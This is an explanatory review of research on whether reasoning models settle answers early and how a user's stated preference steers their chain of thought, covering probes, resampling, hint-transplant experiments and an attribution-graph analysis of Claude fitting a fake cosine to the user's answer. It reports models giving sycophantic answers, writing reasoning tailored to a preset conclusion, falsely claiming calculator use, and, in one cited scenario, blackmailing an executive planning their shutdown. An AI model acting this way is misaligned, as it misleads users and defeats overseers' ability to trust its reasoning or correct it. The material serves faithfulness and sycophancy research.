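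The comparison with GPT-5 nano has a similar problem. Every response in it gave the hinted answer, so a probe only had to determine whether the model would have chosen a different answer without the hint. It could do this by detecting a conflict between the hint and the answer the model initially favoured. That conflict would exist whether the model abandoned its own answer immediately or only after several steps.

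Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify which option the hint named. On general-knowledge questions with an expert's hint, the probe's accuracy for Qwen was 0.99 at the start of the reasoning. It fell to nearly 0.25 in the middle, which is no better than guessing among four options, and rose to 0.95 near the end. The researchers suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer.

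At the end of the reasoning, the probes could still identify the hinted option in responses that had rejected it, so detecting the hint doesn't show that the model has accepted it. The fall in the middle doesn't mean that the hint had stopped mattering, because a model can use any earlier part of its input as it writes, even if the activations at the latest word contain little trace of it.

### Easy and hard questions

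When an answer can be predicted depends heavily on the question's difficulty. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They took easier questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test that mostly requires recall, and harder ones from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

The researchers tried to predict the model's final choice in three ways at many points in each response. They used a probe, cut off the reasoning and made the model answer immediately, and had another AI guess from the text so far. The other AI could decline to guess if the text didn't yet favour an option.

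A simple probe that used only the latest token was little better than guessing. On DeepSeek-R1's answers to the easier questions, it was right 32% of the time, compared with 88% for a probe that combined information from all the tokens so far. This is another reason to be cautious about interpreting the fall in hint recovery that Mirtaheri and Belkin found.

On the easier questions, the better probe and the immediate answers often matched the final choice from the start, while the AI reader couldn't identify it until later. On the harder questions, all three methods started out much less accurate and improved at more similar rates.

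Boppana and colleagues summarize this with a "performativity rate", which compares how quickly the probe's accuracy and the AI reader's accuracy change as the reasoning proceeds. A rate near zero means that the text reveals the answer about as quickly as the model reaches it. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS, the gap between easier and harder questions was smaller (0.435 and 0.227).

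The researchers trained the probes only on the easier questions, so the probes could have missed early answers to the harder ones. But the contrast was almost the same (0.505 and 0.010) when the researchers made DeepSeek-R1 answer immediately, which doesn't require a probe.

In 215 of 522 responses to the easier questions (41%), the probe put DeepSeek-R1's confidence in its final answer at 90% or higher at every step. In one of these responses, about the meaning of "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading hardly changed.

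A high probe reading can still change. On a Python programming question, DeepSeek-R1 first favoured an answer that would have been right for Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. Once the model's reasoning identified the version as Python 3, both the reasoning and the probe's prediction moved to another answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) and *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) both distinguish an answer that a probe can detect from one that the model has decided on.

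Which questions are easy also depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues tested smaller models, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, on the same general-knowledge questions. At the start of the reasoning, larger models' answers were generally more predictable, and those of the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, were barely predictable. More capable models may therefore settle early on answers to questions that earlier models had to work through.

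### How often does the answer never change?

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models answer before any reasoning and again after each sentence of reasoning, then counted how often the answer never changed. The ranges below cover four Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS 20B at two levels of reasoning effort.

| Task | Answers that never changed |
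|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 87% to 99% |
| Writing a search query | 54% to 88% |
| Answering a multiple-choice question | 50% to 68% |
| Solving a mathematics problem with a numerical answer | 8% to 31% |

Part of the difference between the last two rows may come from the number of possible answers. If a model guesses arbitrarily among four options before working out the answer, its initial guess will be right a quarter of the time. An initial guess is much less likely to be right when the answer could be any number.

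A model can keep the same answer throughout its reasoning and still be wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, the model's accuracy was 5.2%, but 39.2% of its answers never changed. Even if every correct answer was among those, the model kept the same wrong answer from beginning to end on at least 34% of the questions. It therefore settles on an answer early for some hard questions too, but most of those answers are wrong.

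*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that answers to school mathematics problems were rarely settled early. Two Qwen 2.5 models solved word problems one step at a time, and fewer than 4% of their correct answers were available after the first step. Decisions don't always settle early either. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a model chose whether to act or abstain. Three-quarters of the way through its reasoning, probes predicted the choice about as well as a classifier that used only the text (an AUC of 0.64 to 0.68, against 0.63). By the end, the probes' AUC was 0.976.

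A model can also settle on an answer well before its reasoning ends, even when it needs to reason to answer correctly. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, excluded questions that their models could answer correctly without reasoning. On the rest, the models usually became confident of their final answer within a single sentence, on average around the middle of the reasoning. Gemma 4 26B often reached that point after 13% to 23% of the text, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43% to 68%. The timing depended more on the type of model than on the difficulty of the task.

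To test whether the later text still mattered, Scalena and colleagues altered some of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's solutions to competition mathematics problems. When they changed a fifth of the numbers before the decisive point, the answer stayed the same 61% of the time, compared with 95% when they changed a fifth of those after it. Changing half the numbers lowered these figures to 27% and 72%. The later steps therefore had some influence on the answer, but much less than the earlier ones. In a chain like this, the later reasoning may mostly support an answer that the earlier reasoning produced.

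### The strength of the first answer

How strongly a model favours an answer at the outset also affects what it writes. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* measured this by asking three models multiple-choice questions without reasoning and recording the probability of each option. The measure is entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

H = −(1 / ln n) · Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here n is the number of options and pᵢ is the probability of option i. A model that gives four options probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% has an entropy of about 0.12, which indicates a strong preference. With probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the entropy is about 0.92.

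The researchers looked most closely at how Mistral 7B answered common-sense questions. When the model strongly preferred one answer at the start, its reasoning was more likely to support that answer. The reasoning also tended to be shorter, with more support for the chosen answer and less explanation of why the alternatives were wrong.

This resembles confirmation bias, the human tendency to look for and interpret information in ways that support existing beliefs. But a model may also be confident because the question is easy and needs less explanation. The clearest signs of a problem are cases where the model was confident and wrong, because reasoning seldom corrected its answer.

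In another test, the researchers gave OLMo 2 7B and Mistral each other's reasoning, using only cases where that reasoning supported a different answer from the one the model reading it had initially preferred. On common-sense questions, OLMo adopted the answer supported by Mistral's reasoning 78% of the time when its own preference was weak, but only 50% when it was strong. For Mistral, the figures were 83% and 51%.

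A model can resist an argument without being biased, since a confident model should need more evidence to change its answer, and the other model's reasoning could be wrong. Whatever the cause, the models often gave an answer that the reasoning they were shown didn't support.

Here too, the effect of reasoning depended on the type of question. Reasoning raised all three models' accuracy on algebra, with OLMo's rising from 24% to 53%, but it lowered Mistral's accuracy on common-sense questions from 71% to 69%. The steps in an algebra problem can contradict a model's first guess. On a common-sense question, the model often has to recall considerations for and against an answer, and its initial preference can influence which ones it recalls.

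### When is early settlement likely?

A model most often settles on its answer before reasoning when it can choose among a few options without working anything out and strongly favours one of them from the start. This happens least often when the answer depends on a calculation the model can't do without writing down the steps.

A request to assess the four-day-week study partly resembles both. The model can form an impression of the study from a short description, as it can with a common-sense question. But if its neutral replies are evenly split, it has no strong preference at the start. The reply to the supporter would then be answer-first only if the supporter's remark created a preference before the reasoning began.

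A user's remark may settle the answer in advance most easily on questions of judgment. Mirtaheri and Belkin found that models were much more likely to switch to the hinted answer on common-sense questions than on algebra, where they often kept their own. Huang and Zhang likewise found that opposing opinions changed Claude Sonnet 5's moral verdicts most often when its answers had been divided beforehand. Users may therefore have the most influence on questions that the model wouldn't have settled early on its own.

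## Where in the reasoning does the user's preference take hold?

If a model hasn't settled on an answer before it starts reasoning, the user's preference can still affect the answer along the way. In some experiments, the bias toward the user's answer grows over the whole chain of thought, while in others most of it comes from one early sentence. These results differ partly because of the methods, since removing the user's opinion partway through tests something different from leaving it in place.

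### Measuring the effect of one sentence

Resampling can show how much a single sentence changes the likely answer. Suppose a model is assessing the four-day-week study for the supporter and has written two sentences. A researcher has it continue from there 100 times, and 70 of the finished replies are favourable. The third sentence in the original reply was "Many workplace trials are smaller than this one." When the researcher includes that sentence and runs another 100 continuations, 85 are favourable. The sentence raised the chance of a favourable verdict by about 15 percentage points.

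This estimate is rough. With 100 continuations at each point, the 95% interval is about plus or minus 11 points. With 20, it would be about plus or minus 25 points, too wide to detect an effect of this size.

Removing a sentence doesn't always remove the idea in it, since the model may bring it up again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore keep resampling until the idea stops reappearing. They tried this on four models playing a company's email assistant, in cases where the model had blackmailed an executive who planned to shut it down. Sentences about self-preservation were easy to remove, and removing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences that laid out a plan mattered more. A reason can therefore be prominent in the text and still have little effect on the decision.

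Resampling replies from the start gives a clue about when the verdict is settled. A model's activations at the end of the prompt are essentially the same in every run, because chance enters only when the software picks each token. If 72 of 100 replies to the supporter are favourable and 28 aren't, the prompt can't have completely fixed the verdict. Either the words sampled before the verdict made the difference, or both verdicts were still possible when the model reached that point. But the prompt may have created a strong leaning towards one verdict, and a sentence or two of the reply may have been enough to settle it.

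### Moving the reasoning to a prompt without the hint

Macar and colleagues wanted to know how much of a hint's influence passes through the written reasoning. They had DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, answer general-knowledge questions 100 times with a hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)," and 100 times without it. The hinted answer was always wrong. The researchers kept 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

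They then pasted the first sentence of each chain into a prompt with the same question but no hint, and had the model continue 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. Since the new prompt contained no hint, any increase in how often the model gave the hinted answer had to come from the transplanted text. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a 2025 post about these experiments, illustrates the method with a 30-sentence chain. The model might give the hinted answer 10% of the time with no transplanted text and 30% of the time with the first eight sentences, so those sentences added 20 percentage points.

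The pull toward the hinted answer usually grew gradually over the chain of thought instead of jumping at any one sentence. The hint also seemed to make the model less likely to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks where a reasoning model goes back to check something, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint.

The post reports that "alternatively" and "maybe" also became less common. A classifier that used only word counts could tell hinted from unhinted reasoning 65% to 75% of the time, depending on the set-up. The researchers also tested whether hints work entirely by suppressing self-correction. They found that suppression explained part of the effect, but found no evidence that it explained all of it.

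A gradual rise doesn't show that the model decided gradually, however. If the model had settled on the professor's answer immediately and then set out its arguments one at a time, the curve would still rise slowly, because each argument would make the answer a little more likely in the prompt without the hint. The experiment measures how much support the text has built up for an answer, and the model may have settled on that answer much earlier.

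Some rise is also inevitable, because the researchers chose chains that ended in the hinted answer. Chains that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would make a useful comparison. If their curves looked the same, the gradual rise would come from reasoning in general and not from hints.

### The case for nudged reasoning

Macar and colleagues argue that the model's reasoning under a hint is genuine but biased. They suggest that a hint might raise the chance of a sentence supporting the hinted answer from 5% to 10%. No single sentence would look strange, but the extra support would add up. This fits the finding that when reasoning written under the hint was transplanted into a prompt without it, the model usually continued without immediately backtracking.

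It would also explain why models so often don't mention hints. Training rewards reasoning that helps a model reach accurate answers, and mentioning a professor's opinion seldom helps it do so. A model can omit the hint without trying to hide its influence.

Their other argument is that hints usually fail. In earlier research they cite, more than 80% of hints didn't change the answer, which would be surprising if models simply adopted a hinted answer and then justified it. Later results weaken this argument a little. In *Lie to Me*, hints changed 20% to 45% of answers on average, depending on the model. The success rate is also little evidence of how hints work when they succeed, because a model could dismiss most hints immediately and adopt the rest just as quickly.

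Macar and colleagues accept that their results partly fit post-hoc reasoning, since the hint makes the model more likely to produce reasons for a particular answer. But they think "nudged" describes the process better because the reasons still contribute to the answer.

A study of job applications in the same paper is closer to the four-day-week example because it involves a judgment with no reference answer. Qwen3 8B decided whether to interview candidates whose résumés were identical except for names suggesting different ethnicities and genders. The model sometimes wrote that a candidate was overqualified, and sentences like that made rejection more likely. Across eight résumés, differences in the kinds of sentences the model wrote accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap in decisions between Black women and White men. The link was statistically significant for five of the eight.

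This suggests that an irrelevant detail can affect a decision largely by changing which considerations the model writes down. But the 77.5% comes from a regression, so an early leaning could have produced both the sentences and the decision.

Nudged reasoning may be very hard to spot. In informal tests the post describes, other models often accepted the biased reasoning. Even leading models of the time did so on questions they could easily answer correctly on their own.

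### Evidence and bare assertions

Where the influence appears in the text may depend on what the prompt contains. Linzmayer and Elhadad (*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, 2026) repeated the transplant experiment on medical questions with the same 14-billion-parameter model. They added to the prompt either a fabricated clinical claim supporting a wrong answer or a bare statement that the wrong answer was correct. They studied 40 reasoning chains, 20 for each type of addition, that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the added sentence.

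In the typical chain written after fabricated evidence, the wrong answer reached a 50% share about 35% of the way through. After a bare assertion, it didn't reach 50% until 72% of the way through. When the researchers put chains that had resisted the added sentence back into the misleading prompt, the wrong answer also became unlikely earlier if the prompt contained fabricated evidence than if it contained an assertion.

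Yet the bare assertion led the model to the wrong answer more often than the fabricated evidence did. On similar questions that the model had first answered correctly, it chose the wrong answer 86% of the time after the assertion and 69% of the time after the fabricated evidence, compared with 5% when it was simply asked again. So with the assertion in the prompt, the wrong answer was likely from the start, but the reasoning by itself did little to support it until near the end. We would expect this pattern if the model took its answer mainly from the prompt rather than from its reasoning.

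The evidence for that interpretation is thin. Only about 12% of the model's misled chains left out the added sentence, so the 40 chains are unusual. Linzmayer and Elhadad also point out that they did not compare these chains with ordinary ones, in which support for an answer may also appear late. Still, the result matters for stance-swap tests, because "I support a four-day week" is closer to a bare assertion than to evidence.

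### Sentences that commit the model

Duszenko looked for single sentences that turn a model toward the user's wrong answer. The study tested four reasoning models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on school science questions that each model usually answered correctly when nobody suggested an answer. Adding only a wrong suggestion rarely changed the answer, so Duszenko put each question at the end of a conversation in which the user had described a personal worry or uncertainty about the topic.

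The importance of sentence k is

importance(k) = accuracy(first k − 1 sentences) − accuracy(first k sentences)

Here accuracy is the share of 20 continuations that end in the correct answer. If 16 of 20 are correct when they start just before a sentence and 5 of 20 when they start just after it, the sentence's importance is 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55. A sentence with an importance of at least 0.50 is a "sycophantic anchor". Unlike the transplant experiment, this test leaves the user's suggestion in the prompt.

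The most detailed results cover 509 conversations with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which gave the user's wrong answer in 101 of them and the correct answer in 408. At least one sentence had an effect this large, in either direction, in 87% of the sycophantic conversations but only 13% of the correct ones. The sycophantic anchors were most common 5% to 15% of the way through the reasoning, which usually means within the first three sentences, since the chains averaged about 20.

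An AI classifier described 41% of the anchors as plausible but false reasoning, and another 22% as treating the user's suggestion as something the answer had to fit. The word "user" appeared in the anchors ten times as often as in the sentences that turned the model toward the correct answer.

Accuracy can't fall by 50 points unless it was at least 50% beforehand. So when the model reached a sycophantic anchor sentence, it was still at least as likely as not to answer correctly, even though it had already read the user's suggestion. This is direct evidence that the prompt had not settled the answer.

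But the study's count of 1,462 sycophantic anchors is hard to reconcile with the formula. That is about ten for each conversation that contained any important sentence. Accuracy can't drop by 50 points ten times in one chain unless it recovers by nearly as much in between, and the study reports only 360 rises of that size. The labels may not follow the formula exactly, so the 87% and the early positions need confirmation.

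Duszenko also trained probes to distinguish sycophantic anchors from sentences that turn the model toward the correct answer. The probes were right 55% to 68% of the time at the last token of the prompt and 73% to 78% of the time at the anchor itself, compared with 50% for guessing. Duszenko concludes that sycophancy builds up during the reasoning and isn't already present at the end of the prompt.

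That conclusion is too strong. An accuracy of 68% suggests that some information was present before the reasoning began. The probes also used only one token's activations, and Boppana and colleagues found that such probes can miss answers that a probe with access to every token can detect. Some of the later improvement may come from the words in the anchor sentence; in one of the four models, a text-only classifier outperformed the probe.

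### Does reasoning make models less sycophantic?

If the user's preference takes hold during the reasoning, making a model reason could give that preference more opportunities to influence the answer. It could also give the model a chance to notice that the user is wrong. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with and without reasoning on about 3,100 questions with a correct answer and 3,100 without one, such as moral dilemmas, questions about social attitudes and requests for feedback on an argument. Some prompts added the user's opinion ("I think the answer is…"), and others said that a Stanford professor considered an answer possibly true.

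Reasoning generally made the models less likely to switch to the suggested answer. On questions that Qwen 2.5 7B had originally answered correctly, the user's opinion changed its answer 38% of the time without reasoning and 8% with it. A professor's opinion did so 84% of the time without reasoning and 21% with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception. Reasoning raised its switching rate from 8% to 17% for a user's opinion and from 16% to 25% for a professor's.

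Feng and colleagues sorted the answers by whether the model followed the suggestion only without reasoning, only with reasoning, both times or neither time. The table totals their counts across the six models.

| Type of question | Whose opinion | Both times | Only without reasoning | Only with reasoning | Neither time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a correct answer | User | 634 | 923 | 444 | 8,294 |
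| Has a correct answer | Professor | 1,263 | 1,610 | 347 | 5,539 |
| No correct answer | User | 2,284 | 1,705 | 1,834 | 9,550 |
| No correct answer | Professor | 6,511 | 4,229 | 551 | 3,565 |

Reasoning prevented far more sycophantic answers than it caused in three of the four rows. In the other row, where users gave their own opinion on a question without a correct answer, it caused slightly more than it prevented. This row is the closest match to the four-day-week example, and the models differed greatly on it. Reasoning prevented 7 sycophantic answers and caused 615 in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while it prevented 624 and caused 86 in Qwen.

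A lower rate of sycophancy doesn't always mean the model kept its original answer. With reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B chose an option that was neither its original answer nor the suggested one in 31% to 37% of cases, compared with 4% to 5% without reasoning. Feng and colleagues see this as independent reasoning, but some of it may be inconsistency.

To follow the models' leanings as they wrote, the researchers used a "tuned lens", which translates the activations at each layer into a prediction of the next token. They compared two answers:

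ΔL = logit(original answer) − logit(suggested answer)

A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. A positive ΔL means the model leans toward its original answer, and a negative ΔL means it leans toward the suggestion.

The three open models the researchers examined already leaned toward the suggested answer at the first token of the response. The lean was smaller when the prompt asked for reasoning, even though the model hadn't done any yet. The researchers then measured the lean, ΔL, at every tenth of the reasoning chain. It grew when the model's answer was sycophantic both with and without reasoning, and also when reasoning caused the sycophantic answer. When reasoning prevented a sycophantic answer, the lean moved back toward the original answer.

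Feng and colleagues conclude that sycophancy develops during reasoning and isn't fixed by the prompt. Their curves support this less strongly than they appear to, because the researchers sorted the reasoning chains by outcome before plotting the curves. Chains that all ended in the suggested answer will lean toward it by the end. Averaging also hides sudden changes. If every chain switched in a single sentence, but at a different point, the average would still change smoothly.

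The written reasoning often gave little sign of these changes. When reasoning had prevented a sycophantic answer, it usually didn't mention the suggestion or spend extra time on the suggested option. Sycophantic answers to questions with a correct answer most often followed inconsistent reasoning, which supported another answer, or none, and then abruptly concluded with the suggested one. On questions without a correct answer, sycophantic answers most often followed one-sided reasoning, which listed the advantages of the suggested option and left out the drawbacks.

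The reasoning that ends abruptly doesn't look nudged, because its steps never led to the conclusion. One-sided reasoning does look nudged, although a model that had already chosen its answer could write the same text. The four-day-week study would probably produce one-sided reasoning.

### Do the written steps carry the answer?

Nudged reasoning can work only if the written steps affect the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by adding mistakes to a model's reasoning or paraphrasing it, and checking whether the answer changed. The paper also tested cutting the reasoning short, which often left the answer the same. The 2025 post's reply to a reader who raised this result is that an unchanged answer doesn't mean the reasoning was useless. A model may start with a hunch and spend some time confirming it, and on a few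 similar problems the check would reveal a mistake.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found that the effect of a mistake depends heavily on how difficult the task is. They took problems a model had solved correctly, corrupted one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. The table shows how often it then reached a wrong answer.

| Model | School mathematics | General knowledge | Hard reasoning problems |
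|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The mistakes differed between tasks, so Jia and Mu also compared similar mistakes. Changing a number made Gemma's answer wrong 3.9% of the time in school mathematics and 64.5% of the time in harder arithmetic. The DeepSeek model, trained on a reasoning model's output, was much better at recovering from mistakes.

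The reported rate for hard reasoning may be too high. People who checked a random sample of Gemma's responses found a rate of 24%, compared with 44% under the study's own labels. But 24% is still higher than the 15% for general knowledge and the 0% for school mathematics.

Across all the tasks, Gemma reached a wrong answer 33.5% of the time when the mistake came a quarter of the way through the reasoning, compared with 22.5% when it came three-quarters of the way through. A small bias in an early sentence could likewise matter more than one near the end, partly because more steps follow from it.

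These planted mistakes may not behave like a model's own biased sentences. In the blackmail scenarios, Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences had almost no effect on the outcome, while sentences with a similar meaning resampled from the model had much larger effects. Models often ignored or corrected text that didn't fit. A nudge wouldn't have this problem, because it consists of sentences the model could easily have written.

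Changing the text also gives the model new text to read, which makes it hard to tell what the original step contributed. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, avoided this with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They gave the model made-up facts that it had to link in two to six steps. At the point where it had written the result of one step, they substituted the activations from a run in which that step had a different result, leaving the visible text unchanged. If the model then gave the final answer implied by the substituted result, the answer depended on that step.

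Patching a step changed the answer for 76.9% of the steps in Qwen3 4B, compared with 11.3% when the researchers patched a random position. Editing the text changed the answer 88.2% of the time, so that test overstated how much the original steps contributed. In the smaller Qwen3 1.7B, patching changed the answer for 68% of steps in two-step problems but only 30% in six-step problems, so harder problems don't always make a model rely more on its written steps.

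The facts were invented, so the model couldn't answer from memory, and nobody suggested an answer. In the experiment by Islam and colleagues, a user did suggest one. Restoring the model's original reasoning then corrected most sycophantic answers on mathematics problems but fewer than a third on pathology images. On the pathology questions, much of the user's influence apparently affected the answer without going through the written reasoning.

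### Why do the experiments disagree?

The evidence that the user's preference takes hold early comes mainly from probes, such as those that Cox and colleagues and Mirtaheri and Belkin applied before the reasoning began. The evidence that its influence builds gradually comes mainly from resampling. These findings conflict partly because the experiments measured different things.

The biggest difference between these studies is what their probes were trained to predict. Cox and colleagues predicted a model's answer when nobody had suggested one. Mirtaheri and Belkin predicted whether the model would switch answers, which a probe might do by detecting that the model was unsure. Duszenko's probes had to predict what kind of sentence would come later, which is harder and less directly related to the answer. Because the targets differ, a high score in one test and a low score in another can both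 be correct.

Macar and colleagues excluded any chain that mentioned the hint, which makes the influence look more gradual than it would in an ordinary sample. Many of Duszenko's most important sentences referred to the user. A sentence such as "Since the user's village was destroyed by a tsunami, I'll choose tidal waves" could change the direction of the reasoning in one step, but the transplant experiment would have left that chain out.

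The tasks also differ. The clearest cases of an answer being settled early came from simple yes-or-no questions. Macar and colleagues instead chose questions on which the model's answers varied enough for a hint to make a difference, and the prompt alone is least likely to settle the answers to those questions.

Different kinds of pressure could also produce different patterns. In Islam and colleagues' study, simply stating the wrong answer in a single message made models adopt it 58% of the time on average, while expressing strong conviction did so only 24% of the time. Linzmayer and Elhadad found that attributing a bare assertion to a patient almost eliminated its effect on GPT-5.4. Unlike a professor's opinion, Duszenko's emotional conversations gave models personal details to use in their reasoning.

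The resampling experiments used fairly small models, none with more than 14 billion parameters in the tests with hints or users' suggestions. Larger models may settle on an answer earlier, but models trained to check their work may recover from an early leaning more often.

On the current evidence, a user's preference often creates a leaning before the reasoning starts, and the reasoning then strengthens or reverses it. This account fits the modest accuracy of probes that predict switches, the early leaning that Feng and colleagues detected, and the mixed answers that models give to the same prompt. It leaves open how quickly the leaning becomes a decision.

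### An experiment that could decide

A better test would resample each chain under two prompts, one with the user's opinion and one without it. Suppose a researcher takes favourable replies to the supporter of the four-day week and cuts them off at several points. The invented figures below show the share of continuations that would be favourable in two cases, either if the model settled on its conclusion early or if many small nudges built up.

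| Reasoning kept | Early settlement, opinion kept | Early settlement, opinion removed | Gradual nudging, opinion kept | Gradual nudging, opinion removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 50% | 72% | 50% |
| First tenth | 97% | 53% | 75% | 53% |
| First half | 99% | 67% | 87% | 67% |
| First nine-tenths | 100% | 95% | 98% | 95% |

We can't tell from a transplant experiment alone whether the model settled early, because the figures with the opinion removed are the same either way. With the opinion kept, the share would jump to nearly 100% after a few sentences if the model settled early and rise slowly otherwise.

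The researcher should do the same with favourable replies to the neutral user, to see how quickly a verdict normally becomes predictable. The test should include separate groups of easy and difficult questions, and chains that mention the user's opinion as well as chains that don't.

A 97% share of favourable verdicts would still show only that the verdict was predictable. To check whether it was fixed, the researcher could add a criticism at that point, such as "There was no control group, so burnout might have fallen anyway." The sentence should come from one of the model's own continuations, since handwritten ones tend to have little effect. If the share then fell sharply, the verdict could still change at that point. If it stayed near 97% and the model explained the criticism away, the verdict was probably fixed. Adding the same criticism to equally favourable replies to the neutral user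 would show whether the supporter's opinion had made the verdict harder to change.

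## Can the backward step be seen in the model's circuits?

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces a line of Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning back to the answer the user had given. The model had divided that answer by five and presented the result as a cosine. The evidence is an attribution graph, which maps how parts of a model's internal activity push it toward the next token.

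### How an attribution graph works

A single neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a copy of the model that replaces its neurons with 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something recognizable, such as Texas or dividing by five. Researchers work out what a feature represents from the passages of text that activate it.

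For a given prompt, the graph links each active feature to the later features it affects, and those to the possible next tokens. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines the strength of a link from a source s to a target t as

A(s → t) = a(s) · w(s → t)

Here a(s) is how active the source is, and w(s → t) is the weight of the connection on that prompt. If a feature for the number 4 has an activation of 2 and its connection to the target has a weight of 0.6, it adds 1.2 to the target. Researchers discard the weak connections and group related features by hand. A circuit is the set of features and connections that together carry out a computation.

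Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph shows Dallas features activating Texas features, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento".

That second step is necessary because the graph describes the copy, which reproduces the original model imperfectly. A graph is therefore only a hypothesis about the original model until researchers change the features in that model and see what happens.

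### The cosine problem

The user asks for floor(5*cos(23423)), which is five times the cosine of 23,423, rounded down to a whole number. The user adds, "I worked it out by hand and got 4", and asks Claude to check this, thinking step by step but briefly. Claude correctly writes that a cosine lies between −1 and 1, that five times a cosine lies between −5 and 5, and that "floor" means rounding down. It then writes that the cosine is about 0.8 and that five times this is about 4, so the answer is 4, "confirming your calculation".

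Claude can't calculate this cosine directly. In the graph for the digit 8 in "0.8", features for the user's 4, for 5 and for dividing by 5 together activate a feature group that the researchers labelled "4/5 → 0.8", which promotes the digit 8. The model had calculated the cosine value that would make the next line give the user's answer.

The true cosine is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians, the usual convention in mathematics. Five times that is about 3.78, so the correct answer is 3. (In degrees the cosine is about 0.92 and the answer is 4, but Claude treated the number as radians when asked the same question without a suggested answer.) Because 0.755 happens to round to 0.8, a reader who checked that line with a calculator might accept it as reasonable rounding and miss both the error it causes and where the number came from.

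Lindsey and colleagues compared this with two other prompts. One replaced the cosine with the square root of 0.64 and kept the user's claim to have got 4. Claude again wrote 0.8, but this time the graph showed it finding the square root of 64, which is 8. Its written steps matched the computation in the graph.

In the other prompt, the researchers asked for the cosine without suggesting an answer. Claude claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and gave a cosine of −0.8939 and a final answer of −5. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, so the model was apparently guessing, though the researchers couldn't rule out a computation that their method had missed.

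Working backward isn't always a fault. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" were active before it began the second line and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme, much as a poet might plan a line around its last word. In the cosine example, working backward was a problem because Claude presented a number chosen to fit the answer as support for that answer.

### Two checks

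The researchers first suppressed each of the five feature groups in the path. Claude originally had a 67% chance of writing 8 as the first token after "0.". That chance fell to 9% or less in all five tests. The most likely token became 4 in three tests, 3 in another and 9 in the last.

These results support the graph, but the suppression set features to minus five times their normal level, and a change that large could have side effects. The test in which 9 became most likely is also weaker evidence than the others, because a cosine of 0.9 would still have led to the user's answer of 4.

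For the second check, they changed the answer the user claimed to have reached.

| User's answer | Cosine Claude wrote | Final answer, cosine problem | Final answer, square-root problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 4 | 4 |

In the cosine problem, the cosine Claude gave was always exactly a fifth of the user's answer. When the user gave the correct answer, 3, Claude reached it from a false cosine of 0.6. In the square-root problem, Claude kept the correct answer whatever the user said, although it sometimes wrote confusingly that its original calculation had been wrong.

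This check is a form of stance-swap test, so it needs no access to the model's internals. The graph adds an explanation of how the model produced a single reply. It shows the model doing the division rather than, for example, trying several cosines and keeping one that fitted.

### What the graph adds to a probe

Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes could identify a hinted option even in responses that had rejected it. A probe might likewise detect the user's 4 in both of Claude's problems. The graph distinguishes the two problems because it shows the 4 feeding into the reasoning only in the cosine problem. Unlike steering, the graph also shows steps between the user's answer and the output.

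The cosine case is also unusually easy to judge because a cosine depends only on its angle, so the user's final answer should not affect its calculation. If the graph shows that the answer determined the supposed cosine, the written derivation can't be how the model found that value.

It is less clear why Claude relied on the user. Lindsey and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that Claude tailored the steps to reach the suggested answer. But trusting the user may have been sensible, since the user claimed to have done the calculation and Claude couldn't do it. If the answer were 4, the cosine would have to be at least 0.8. Claude's clear mistake was to treat a number derived from the user's answer as independent confirmation of that answer, which made the argument circular.

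By the fourth line, Claude was using 4 as its target, but the graph doesn't show when it adopted that target. The graph covers a single token in that line, and the first three lines would be true whatever the answer was. Claude might have settled on 4 before it started writing or only when it needed a value for the cosine.

### The missing part of the circuit

The researchers couldn't explain why Claude attended to the user's answer. Attention is the part of a model that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. Their graphs take the pattern of attention as given, so they show how the model used the 4 but not why it attended to it. The researchers conjecture that features related to sycophancy might have been responsible.

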